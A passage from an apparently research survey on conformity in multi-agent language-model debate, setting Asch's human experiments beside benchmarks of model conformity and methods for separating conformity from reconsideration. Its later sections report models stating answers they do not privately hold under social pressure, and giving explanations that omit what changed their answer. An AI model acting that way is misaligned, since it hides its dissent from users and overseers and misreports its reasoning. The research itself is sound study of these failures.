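|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | 2.58 (67.2) | 2.47 (74.0) | 3.04 (71.5) |
| Essays | 1.54 (74.2) | 1.47 (80.6) | 2.24 (82.8) |
| Practical problems | 1.52 (66.9) | 1.48 (76.3) | 1.67 (76.4) |
| Creative writing | 2.21 (76.5) | 2.21 (80.2) | 2.68 (80.4) |

Standard debate made the outputs better and slightly more alike, though the variety of Llama-3.2-3B's research ideas fell more, from 3.13 to 2.72. Going from one exchange to five raised the quality of Qwen3-8B's research ideas from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowered their variety from 2.54 to 2.38. That suits someone who wants one strong idea. The larger problem is that the model's outputs are repetitive even without debate, since five essays from independent runs have only as much variety as about one and a half distinct essays.

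Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Agents with the same prompt have no lasting point of view, so they drift towards the group (*identity drift*). Agents that read every peer's response see the most common ideas most often, and these crowd out the rest (*majority pull*). The first change in the last column addresses identity drift by giving each agent a lasting way of thinking, such as analytical, emotional or practical. The second addresses majority pull by showing each agent only the two responses least like its own. When agents had these thinking styles, variety on research ideas was 2.75 if they read the two most similar responses, 2.88 if they read two at random and 3.04 if they read the two least similar.

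Together the changes more than undid the effect of debate, raising variety above the level of independent answers. Much of the increase may come from the different prompts, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test the thinking styles without debate. They also offer a proof that convergence within teams must make the outputs of separate teams more alike. But five teams could each agree unanimously on a different plan, so the proof assumes what it needs to show. The measured fall in variety is better evidence for the claim, and suggests that teams drift towards answers the model already favours. Tao and colleagues saw a similar drift when single models revised their answers.

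Extra variety sometimes made the answers less useful. One prompt asked how to carry a lamp that was too big for a backpack, using the backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. The modified debate produced a reflection on the lamp's value and never explained how to carry it. Such failures matter for plans, which usually have to meet fixed constraints.

Using different models had a larger effect than either change. On the practical problems, choosing the best of five independent answers gave a variety score of 2.89 when the answers came from five different models, compared with 1.52 for five copies of Qwen3-8B. Debate among the different models lowered the score to 2.63, still far above the 1.67 that the copies reached with both changes. Some of that variety may be differences in style, because the score reflects wording as well as ideas.

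## Conformity to a majority in people and in language models

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when several peers give the same wrong one. Most studies of this behavior copy an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch first published in 1951, which tested whether people would deny what they could plainly see because everyone around them did.

### Asch's line experiments

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full procedure. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom, looked at a line and called out in turn which of three other lines had the same length. All but one were confederates following a script. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line, which differed from the right one by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

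Students who judged the lines alone made errors less than 1% of the time. The 123 who faced a majority made errors on 36.8% of the 12 critical trials. About a quarter of them made no errors on these trials, and another quarter made eight or more.

In the magazine article *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes what participants who yielded to the majority said afterwards. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right, and some had not wanted to spoil the results. Many suspected that the others were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. All of those who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

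Asch also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had little effect, but subjects erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% of the time against three. Larger majorities, of up to 15, added little more.

Subjects made fewer errors when the majority was not unanimous. With one partner who gave the right answers, they erred only a quarter as often. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one confederate chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice. But when a partner who had been giving the right answers joined the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the same level as for subjects without a partner.

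*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries that used Asch's task. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and conformity tended to be higher in countries where people give more weight to the goals of their group, so there is no fixed human rate to compare a model with. Bond and Smith also warn against comparing a new result with one classic experiment, since studies differ in the size of the majority, the lines shown and how well the subject knows the others. One of Asch's own early figures was uncertain by about ten points either way from chance alone.

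### Evidence and approval

Asch's subjects had at least two reasons to yield, which Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. *Informational influence* is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". *Normative influence* is an influence to meet other people's expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but a person can also say something without believing it, or learn from an opponent without wanting to please them.

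Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with three confederates and changed the social setting. In the anonymous version, subjects sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. The table gives the average number of errors towards the majority's answer on 24 critical trials.

| Setting | Errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
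| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with prizes for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after writing down one's own answer (two versions) | 1.67 and 2.52 |

The prizes were theatre tickets, and each wrong answer counted against the group. Subjects could help their group only by being accurate, yet they made twice as many errors as subjects in the anonymous version without prizes. Seven of the 15 mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, while nobody in the anonymous version did. Anonymity alone removed only about a sixth of the errors. This figure may understate normative influence, because many subjects did not realise that the others could not identify their answers.

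A language model has no friendships or reputation to protect. The word "normative" can still describe its behaviour if its answer depends on social details in the prompt that have no bearing on which answer is right, such as whether the other participants will see its vote. This use of the word leaves open whether the model wants approval.

### When following a majority is rational

Informational influence can be entirely reasonable. Suppose a question has $K$ options. An agent gives probability $a$ to its own answer, A, and probability $b$ to another option, B. Then $n$ peers all answer B. If each peer is right with probability $q$, errs independently of the others and is equally likely to pick any wrong option, Bayes' rule makes B more likely than A when

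$$\left(\frac{q(K-1)}{1-q}\right)^n > \frac{a}{b}$$

With four options and peers who are right 60% of the time, each peer who answers B multiplies the odds of B over A by 4.5. An agent that gives A 70% and B 10% should switch once two peers answer B, since $4.5^2 \approx 20$ is greater than 7. An agent that gives A 97% and B 1% should keep A if three peers answer B but switch if four do.

By this arithmetic, Asch's subjects had reason to doubt themselves. If a subject is 99% sure of his answer, considers the two other lines equally unlikely, and the others are also right 99% of the time, then one person who disagrees should leave him undecided and a second should change his mind. Deutsch and Gerard make the same point without the mathematics when they say that a subject with his eyes closed might safely stake his life on the unanimous judgement of the others.

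The rule depends heavily on the peers' errors being independent. If four peers all copied the first one to speak, they provide only as much evidence as one peer, and the agent that was 97% sure should keep its answer. Instances of a single model can be nearly as redundant even without copying, because they share errors. An agent that sees only a list of answers cannot tell these cases apart.

Conformity is not a fault in itself, because the majority is sometimes right. A useful agent has to follow right majorities more readily than wrong ones, and a test must include both to measure this. If a test had only wrong majorities, a model that never followed its peers would get a perfect score, even though it would learn nothing from them when they were right.

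### The first tests on models

In an early experiment, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Conformity in Large Language Models*, 2024) showed models the scripted answers of other participants. The more participants there were, the more the models conformed. Llama-3-8B became much less accurate when the participants all gave the same answer, but adding participants with differing answers had little effect. This suggests that unanimity, rather than the dialogue format, caused the drop.

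Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested right majorities as well. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of them requiring reasoning, and up to six scripted peers. It uses five protocols:

- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** six peers give the right answer first.
- **Wrong Guidance:** six peers give the same wrong answer first.
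- **Trust:** the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the test question.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the test question.

The Correct Guidance column shows the percentage of questions a model got wrong alone that it then got right. The other columns show the percentage of questions it got right alone that it then got wrong.

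| Model | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Qwen2-7B followed almost any majority, right or wrong. The three larger models followed right majorities two to three times as readily as wrong ones. Unanimous peers therefore correct more of Qwen2-72B's answers than they spoil, unless there are about twice as many questions on which they could mislead it as questions on which they could correct it. These models are old, but comparing their responses to right and wrong majorities is more informative than the Wrong Guidance column alone.

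Weng and colleagues call all of these figures conformity rates, but the name does not fit the Doubt column. A model that errs there has abandoned a correct answer that it gave when asked alone and that all its peers gave too. This looks more like distrust, or confusion caused by the earlier wrong answers.

Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain answers they had changed under peer influence. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. Models' own accounts, like those of Asch's subjects, are a poor measure of conformity. In the Trust protocol, a prompt to double-check lowered Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

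The peers in these experiments mostly stated answers without arguing for them. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, instead gave a model written arguments from five peers, and instructed anywhere from zero to all five to defend a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such opponents, but their accuracy collapsed when opponents became the majority, at three. With five, Gemma3 12B scored below 10%. Longer arguments and more capable opponents also lowered accuracy more. But each added opponent replaced a peer that had been trying to answer correctly, so the collapse reflects the loss of good advice as well as the extra bad advice.

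### Frontier models and plausible alternatives

Recent frontier models also conform, but how much depends on the answer that the majority gives. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon on ten sentences with a missing word. One sentence, for example, said that a soup was surprisingly good despite its plain appearance, with the last adjective left blank. The procedure had three steps:

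1. Each model filled each blank 100 times. Any word that it wrote at least five times counted as one of its preferred words.
2. Another model supplied words that fitted the blank but that the tested model had never written. They were near, medium or far in meaning from its favourite word.
3. The tested model chose among four words 100 times alone, and another 100 times after reading that $n$ other participants had all chosen a particular word. This was always the less popular word of the pair under test.

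If $\hat{s}_0$ is the share of trials in which the model chose that word alone, and $\hat{s}_n$ the share after it read the others' answers, the conformity shift is

$$\Delta_n = \hat{s}_n - \hat{s}_0$$

The average shift from a model's favourite word to another of its preferred words was 22 points with one other participant and 49 points with ten participants. The next table compares the alternatives.

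| Alternative to the model's favourite word | Average shift with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another preferred word | 49 points |
| A new word near in meaning | 30 points |
| A new word with some of the same meaning | 24 points |
| A new word far in meaning | 0 points |

Group size had much the same effect as in Asch's experiments. The average shifts grew as groups increased to five participants, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. In the first row, shifts ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That row includes only 36 questions. Just two of them come from Gemini 4 Argon, because that model rarely used more than one word for the same blank.

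A large shift between two suitable words does little harm, since neither is wrong. The Bayesian rule also predicts the most movement here, because $a/b$ is small when the agent is nearly undecided. The zero in the last row is more reassuring. Answers from ten truly independent participants ought to be strong evidence even for a surprising word, so the models must have given the list little weight when they could judge the word for themselves. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, some people yielded even when the majority's line was wrong by seven inches.

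Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its first answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test such a series, but they found a 43-point shift between words close in meaning and words that partly overlap in meaning, which makes the idea credible.

### Group labels

In people, conformity depends strongly on who makes up the majority. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) found that subjects gave an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when the experiment did not mention groups. They did so 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% of the time when it belonged to another group.

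Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether labels affect models in the same way. They used 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and nine tasks ranging from science questions and logic puzzles to a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model first answered alone, and only the questions it got right counted. It was then given the same question in a new conversation, below the answers of seven scripted participants who had all chosen the same wrong option.

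Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 40.8% of the time, and the other 11 averaged about 11%. The following table shows the rates when the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled the participants.

| Labels | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
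| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The direction matches the human results, but the increase for the model's own group is much smaller, and for model families it could be due to chance. The colour labels are the clearest sign of a bias, because a participant's colour is unrelated to the answer. Model family is relevant, but models from one family share more errors, so their agreement should count for less.

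Humans were the exception among the outsiders, since the 11.8% rate for a human majority was not reliably different from the rate without labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models were trained to respect human input, or because they assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

Claims of trustworthiness had a similar effect, even though the model could not verify them. Conformity averaged 19.6% when a one-sentence label described the wrong majority as safety-certified, and 6.2% when the label described it as lacking certification.

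### Allies and reasoning

One ally made much less difference to the models than to Asch's subjects. When one of the seven unlabelled participants gave the right answer, average conformity rose from 13.3% to 14.1%, an increase that could be due to chance. The effect differed between large and small models, as these rates on eight of the tasks show.

| Participants with the right answer, out of seven | Models of 3–4 billion parameters | 7–14 billion | 27–72 billion |
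|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models conformed at a low rate to begin with and had little room to improve, but one ally still removed only about 15% of their conformity, compared with three-quarters for Asch's subjects. The smaller models seem to have responded to the number of peers behind each answer, giving up the wrong one mainly as its majority disappeared. Soffer and colleagues cite two papers with conflicting results on allies. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) found that a few right answers among the peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a single right answer increased it in most models.

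When participants had group labels, an ally could increase conformity. Conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when a participant from the other group gave the right answer. When the majority came from the other group and the ally from the model's own, conformity fell from 7.6% to 5.2%. A list that mixes the two groups may make the labels more noticeable. In a real team, a correction from the only outsider could therefore make the other members more likely to accept the error.

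The models behind all these rates had to answer with a single letter. When they reasoned step by step first, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The group labels also lost most of their effect, with conformity averaging 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other. This is encouraging for current systems, which usually reason before answering. However, Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, and they cite Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), who found that reasoning also makes models less likely to accept correct ones.

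### Social pressure without a right answer

When a question has a right answer, it is hard to separate normative from informational influence, because the peers might know something. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore asked six models to vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several other people preferred the other. They then added a sentence to the prompt that changed the social setting.

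Four of the six models voted with the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Naming the ballot barely changed how often GPT-5.1 conformed, but the model conformed much more when told in the prompt that the vote would count in a performance review. Llama-3.1-8B did not conform in any condition, even when the others had seen the room and it had not.

Whether the ballot is secret has no bearing on which fruit suits the room, so comparing secret and open ballots is a fair test of normative influence in the behavioural sense. The comparison between long-term colleagues and strangers who would soon leave is a weaker test. Models conformed more with colleagues, but colleagues have to live with the choice, which is a good reason to consider their wishes. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but five of the six models had almost no randomness in their answers,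 so the repeats add little to the effective sample size.

Four of the six models were also more likely to agree with a speaker whom others had backed in earlier meetings. In three models, some of this effect carried over to a different speaker who wore a shirt of the same colour.

Bito and colleagues also looked for a difference inside Llama-3.1-70B. In roughly the first 25 layers, the sentence about a named ballot and the sentence about well-informed peers changed the model's internal state in different directions. This is weak evidence for two kinds of conformity, because two sentences with different meanings would probably do that anyway. It also doesn't show whether a model that yields still represents the answer it abandoned.

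According to Bito and colleagues, *Herd behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) varied models' confidence in their own answers separately from their peers' confidence. How often models changed their answers depended on the gap between the two and on the format in which they saw their peers' responses. Giving way to more confident peers is sensible only if their confidence reflects their accuracy.

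### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The experiments measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. GPT-4o erred on 24.4% of questions under BenchForm's Wrong Guidance, but this does not show that it conforms more than the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, or that models conform less than people.

| Experiment | Peers | Questions | What counted as conformity |
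|---|---|---|---|
| Asch | A roomful of students speaking aloud | Lines that almost everyone matches correctly alone | An error when the majority was wrong |
| Weng and colleagues (Wrong Guidance) | Six scripted answers | Reasoning questions the model got right alone | Any wrong answer |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | One to ten scripted answers | Blanks that several words could fill | A rise in the share of choices for the peers' word |
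| Soffer and colleagues | Seven scripted letters | Questions the model got right alone | The peers' wrong answer only |
| Bito and colleagues | A few stated preferences | A choice of fruit | A vote for the peers' fruit |

Task difficulty alone can greatly change the conformity rate. Soffer and colleagues found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. A right answer to a hard question may have been partly luck, and it is reasonable for a model to change an answer it has little confidence in. Changing the prompt to label the participants as members of Group Green also cut the average rate from 13.3% to 4.2%, a bigger change than the gap between most of the models.

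Agents in a standard debate also see their own previous answer, which neither Soffer and colleagues nor Rajasekaran and Vasileiou showed to their models. When Deutsch and Gerard's subjects wrote down an answer before hearing the others, their errors fell by about two-thirds or more. If models react the same way, scripted tests that leave out the model's previous answer overstate conformity in debate.

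Scripted peers also create a situation that may be rare in practice, in which one agent is right and seven others agree on the same wrong answer. If all eight are copies of one model, a question that misleads seven will usually mislead the eighth. If the situation arose on one question in a hundred, an agent that conformed 13.3% of the time would abandon a right answer on about one question in 750. Narrow majorities should be more common, and the large models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment followed a wrong majority of four to three only 1.3% of the time.

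## Telling conformity from reconsideration and persuasion

An agent that switches to the majority's answer has not necessarily conformed, and each possible explanation for the switch needs its own comparison.

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The agent would have changed its answer anyway | Ask it again without showing it any peers |
| It followed the peers' answers | Show it those answers without reasons, and compare with asking it again alone |
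| It responded to repeated text, whoever wrote it | Repeat the same answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone |
| The peers' reasons persuaded it | Add the reasons, and compare with adding text that has no bearing on the question |
| It changed only its statement | Ask for its answer where the peers cannot see it |

### Asking again without peers

Hao and colleagues built their experiment around the first two comparisons. They used 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which their five GPT-4o agents had disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered again in three separate calls, each starting from its round 0 answer. The self-reflection call contained only a request to reconsider, the stance-only call also included the four peers' answers, and the full-reasoning call included both their answers and their reasoning.

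The agents changed their answers in 37.0% of pairs after self-reflection, 46.9% after exchanging only their stances and 50.6% after exchanging their full reasoning. Most of the answer changes that look like peer influence in a debate could therefore have happened without peers, at least on questions on which the agents already disagreed.

Hao and colleagues count as conformity only the 960 pairs mentioned earlier, in which an agent kept its answer when reflecting alone but switched after seeing its peers' answers. Those pairs make up 29.3% of the 3,277 in which the agent kept its answer under self-reflection. In another 487 pairs, the agent switched to a peer's answer only when it saw the reasoning.

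| When the agent changed its answer | Pairs | Corrections | Corruptions | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| On seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only on seeing the peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Corrections outnumbered corruptions most clearly when the agents had no peers to read.

The 29.3% probably overstates conformity, because the control is a single call and GPT-4o can answer the same prompt differently. On GPQA-Diamond, two answers to an identical round 0 prompt differed 22.4% of the time, even with randomness set to its minimum. The main experiment allows a rough check. In 1,094 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it did not see its peers' answers but changed it when it did. In 581 pairs it did the reverse. Random variation between calls would produce both patterns equally often, so only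 the excess of 513 pairs, about 10% of the total, is clearly due to the peers. That figure may be too low, since peers who agree with an agent can also make it less likely to change its answer.

The wording of the control also affects how often agents change their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, they changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A fair control therefore has to give the same instruction as the condition with peers, as Hao and colleagues' control did.

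### Which way agents move

Whether following peers helps depends on the peers' answers. Among agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it under self-reflection, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers who were right. To measure the effect of peers' answers directly, Hao and colleagues took 250 such cases and used the answer key to construct those answers.

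| Peers with the right answer, out of four | Agents right afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One peer with the right answer made little difference when three others shared a wrong one. Most of the improvement came when the right answer became as common as the wrong one. GPT-4o did more than count answers, however, because it was right in more than half of these ties, while choosing at random would have made it right in at most half.

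The natural data also suggest that the agents had some ability to tell good answers from bad. Hao and colleagues compared agents that had equal numbers of peers on their side. When agents saw only their peers' answers, those with a wrong answer switched to a right one 33.1% of the time when a peer offered it, while those with the right answer switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. When they also saw the peers' reasoning, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%. Seeing reasoning raised both rates by about the same amount, so it made the agents more likely to switch but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

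Seeing peers' reasoning did not improve the majority vote more than self-reflection did. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time in round 0 and 77.35% of the time after either self-reflection or full reasoning. Full reasoning gained 107 questions and lost another 107 relative to self-reflection, and it used 57% more tokens (7,019 per question instead of 4,469). Comparing full reasoning only with the round 0 vote would have credited the exchange with a gain that the agents could have made alone.

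These rates vary widely between models. The next table covers MMLU-Pro questions on which copies of each model disagreed.

| Model | Questions with disagreement | Changed when alone | Conformed, if stable alone | Corrections and corruptions among those who conformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% | 349 and 295 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% | 40 and 39 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% | 39 and 37 |

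Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often when it saw peers' answers (47.8%) than when it reconsidered alone. Without the reconsideration control, researchers would have attributed those changes to peers, but on balance peers' answers seem to have made the model less likely to change. Its conformity rate also covers only the unusual quarter of pairs that were stable to begin with.

Hao and colleagues then tried to reduce harmful conformity. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using information available in round 0, such as how many peers disagreed. The 20% of agents that the model rated most likely to do so were given an extra instruction to change their answer only for a concrete reason, not "merely because other agents selected a different option". In that group, corruptions fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrections by 2.1 and moves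 between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy did not detectably change.

The same instruction did far better in a preliminary test, raising accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1% among the agents most at risk. But that test included only agents that had started with the right answer, so getting them to keep it could only help. In real use, nobody knows which agents those are.

### Repeated text and reasons

An agent in the stance-only condition reads several lines that assert an answer, and it might respond to the lines themselves rather than to the fact that peers wrote them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read six inserted lines and answered again. Usually the lines all asserted whichever wrong option the model had considered most likely. The table shows how often models gave up a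 right answer.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six statements of the wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statements from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same statements from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Statements attributed to people were slightly less effective than unattributed ones. Repeating a statement did not always make it more effective. In a further test on two of the models, one unattributed line changed 91.6% of right answers and six identical lines changed 74.7%, while one named speaker changed 51.3% and six named speakers changed 62.7%.

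Peers may still matter despite this result, because an unattributed statement that "the answer is B" may look like a hint from whoever wrote the prompt, which could carry more weight than a stranger's opinion. The models were also small and had to answer with a single letter, and Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity. Still, the experiment shows the need for a condition that removes the speakers, which most conformity studies, including Hao and colleagues' own, lack. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 29.3% is a response to peers as such.

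Tests of persuasion need a similar control, because adding reasons to a message also makes it longer. Hao and colleagues compared four messages from a single peer that all supported the same wrong answer. The prompt presented the right answer as the agent's own earlier answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
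| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that did not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages show how often each model adopted the wrong answer. They are much higher than in ordinary debate because the researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between rows are more informative. For GPT-4o, generic text that merely looked like reasoning produced more than half of the extra effect of a wrong argument. In one such text, the peer wrote that its choice fitted the "overall direction" of the question. Generic text of this kind made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to follow the peer.

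All three models moved further when given an argument about the question than when given a generic text, so they did respond to content. The arguments were about 100 tokens longer, though, which may explain some of the difference.

### Private answers

Social psychologists distinguish *public compliance*, in which a person changes only what they say, from *private acceptance*, in which they also change their mind. Normative influence, in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, can produce compliance without acceptance. In a team of agents, this hides disagreement that could still correct the group.

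The simplest test is to ask each agent again in private. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, asked groups of five GPT-3.5 agents, playing people from different countries, for private opinions on international relations before and after a debate. Of the agents that began as the only dissenter, 46% gave a different private opinion afterwards, mostly the group's answer. These private changes suggest acceptance, though some of the dissenters would presumably have changed without a debate, since 31% of the agents that began in a majority of four also changed.

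Later experiments asked for an agent's private and public answers at the same point in a discussion. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents discuss decisions such as whether to submit a paper. At each turn, an agent chose a side privately and then publicly. Without added pressure, the two choices differed about 3% of the time. When the prompt gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a risk to its career, that agent's choices differed about 40% of the time. The average rate under pressure varied by model, from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

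Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-the-record answers as beliefs. An agent told that its reply is confidential may write what a person in that role would say in confidence. The problem is greater when the prompt supplies the private view. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave most agents in each group a private objection to a norm and told them they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these agents did not oppose the norm in public. The rate was still 52% to 92% when the prompt omitted the instruction to fit in and the claim that others supported the norm. The experiment measures how models play an assigned part, so it cannot show whether discussion changes a view that a model reached by itself.

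Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, avoided that problem by using factual tasks and tracking the agents' own answers. They defined *withholding* as stating the majority's answer when the agent's last private answer differed from the majority it could see. If the agent's new private answer had also moved, they counted the case as *internalization* too. "Withholding" is a misleading name for cases that meet both definitions, because the agent has no private dissent left to withhold. When the researchers made agents state their private answers, discussion helped more in only one of four models, GPT-4o mini. In the other three, public and private answers already matched.

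### Reading an unstated premise

A private answer is still something the model writes in response to a prompt. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model instead. They used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The answer is Madrid, and the intermediate fact, which nobody mentions, is Spain. The procedure was as follows:

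1. The model answers alone. Only questions it gets right go further.
2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. They do not mention Italy.
3. The model answers again. Just before its first word, the researchers record its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text.
4. A method called the Jacobian lens converts the activations into a ranking of the words that the model is prepared to produce. The researchers check whether "Spain" is among the top 100 in a vocabulary of at least 128,000.

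The score is the share of readings in which the original intermediate fact appears in the top 100, minus the share in which an unrelated place or institution does. A score of 0 means the fact appeared in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated place or institution.

Ni and Zou first tried to read the answer itself, but the method failed a basic check. In 1,000 cases where a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular letter, it never ranked an agent's own preferred letter first. An intermediate fact is easier to separate from the answer that the model is about to state. Agents almost never gave in on questions about capitals, so that example is only an illustration. Most of the cases concerned where people were born or where universities are.

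The next table gives the results for agents facing three peers. "Hidden" means the researchers replaced the agent's first answer in the prompt with a note that it had submitted one. The scores are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
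| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three models, agents that stated the peers' answer still represented the premise of their own answer. Llama barely did so until the researchers hid its first answer.

The jump from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B may matter more for designing debates than the scores do. The questions and peers were the same, and only the text of the agent's own earlier turn changed. Seeing its earlier answer apparently made the model more likely to keep it, much as writing down an answer did for Deutsch and Gerard's subjects. Llama's result moved in the opposite direction, but its prompt format was also different.

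A model can represent a premise without believing it. The words "Sagrada Familia" may activate a representation of Spain whatever the model concludes. Models that had never answered the question before hearing the peers also represented the original premise, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50. On average, agents that gave in represented both the original premise and the one behind the peers' answer, except in Llama, where the signal for the peers' premise was negligible.

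If the agents still believed the original premise, it should also be able to guide their answers. To test this, Ni and Zou strengthened the signal for that premise in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated signal. The difference was smaller in Qwen3.6-27B (19% against 9%), and Gemma and Llama showed no effect. These figures are for the signal strength that worked best, which they chose afterwards. The results are reasonable evidence of compliance without acceptance in the smaller Qwen model and weaker evidence in the other models.

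A low score also does not show that an agent has accepted the answer it gives. When a coordinator ordered agents to state something false regardless of what they believed, nearly all obeyed, and the scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three models. The agents were plainly complying, yet the method found almost no trace of their own view in those three.

When three copies of a model debated freely, after one exchange a vote based on readings of their activations was no more accurate than a vote based on what they wrote. For Qwen3.5-4B, the activation vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the written vote.

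### What a transcript can show

A transcript that records every agent's answer in every round is enough to measure convergence and to check whether a peer had already given an agent's new answer. With an answer key, it can also be used to count corrections and corruptions. It is much harder to determine why an agent changed its answer. Hao and colleagues' transcripts show 2,141 switches to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition. In 1,181 of those cases, the same agent had also changed its answer when asked to reconsider alone, though not always to the same option.

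The agents' explanations do not fill this gap. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify their changed answers, the explanations were usually about the subject of the question and left out the inserted lines.

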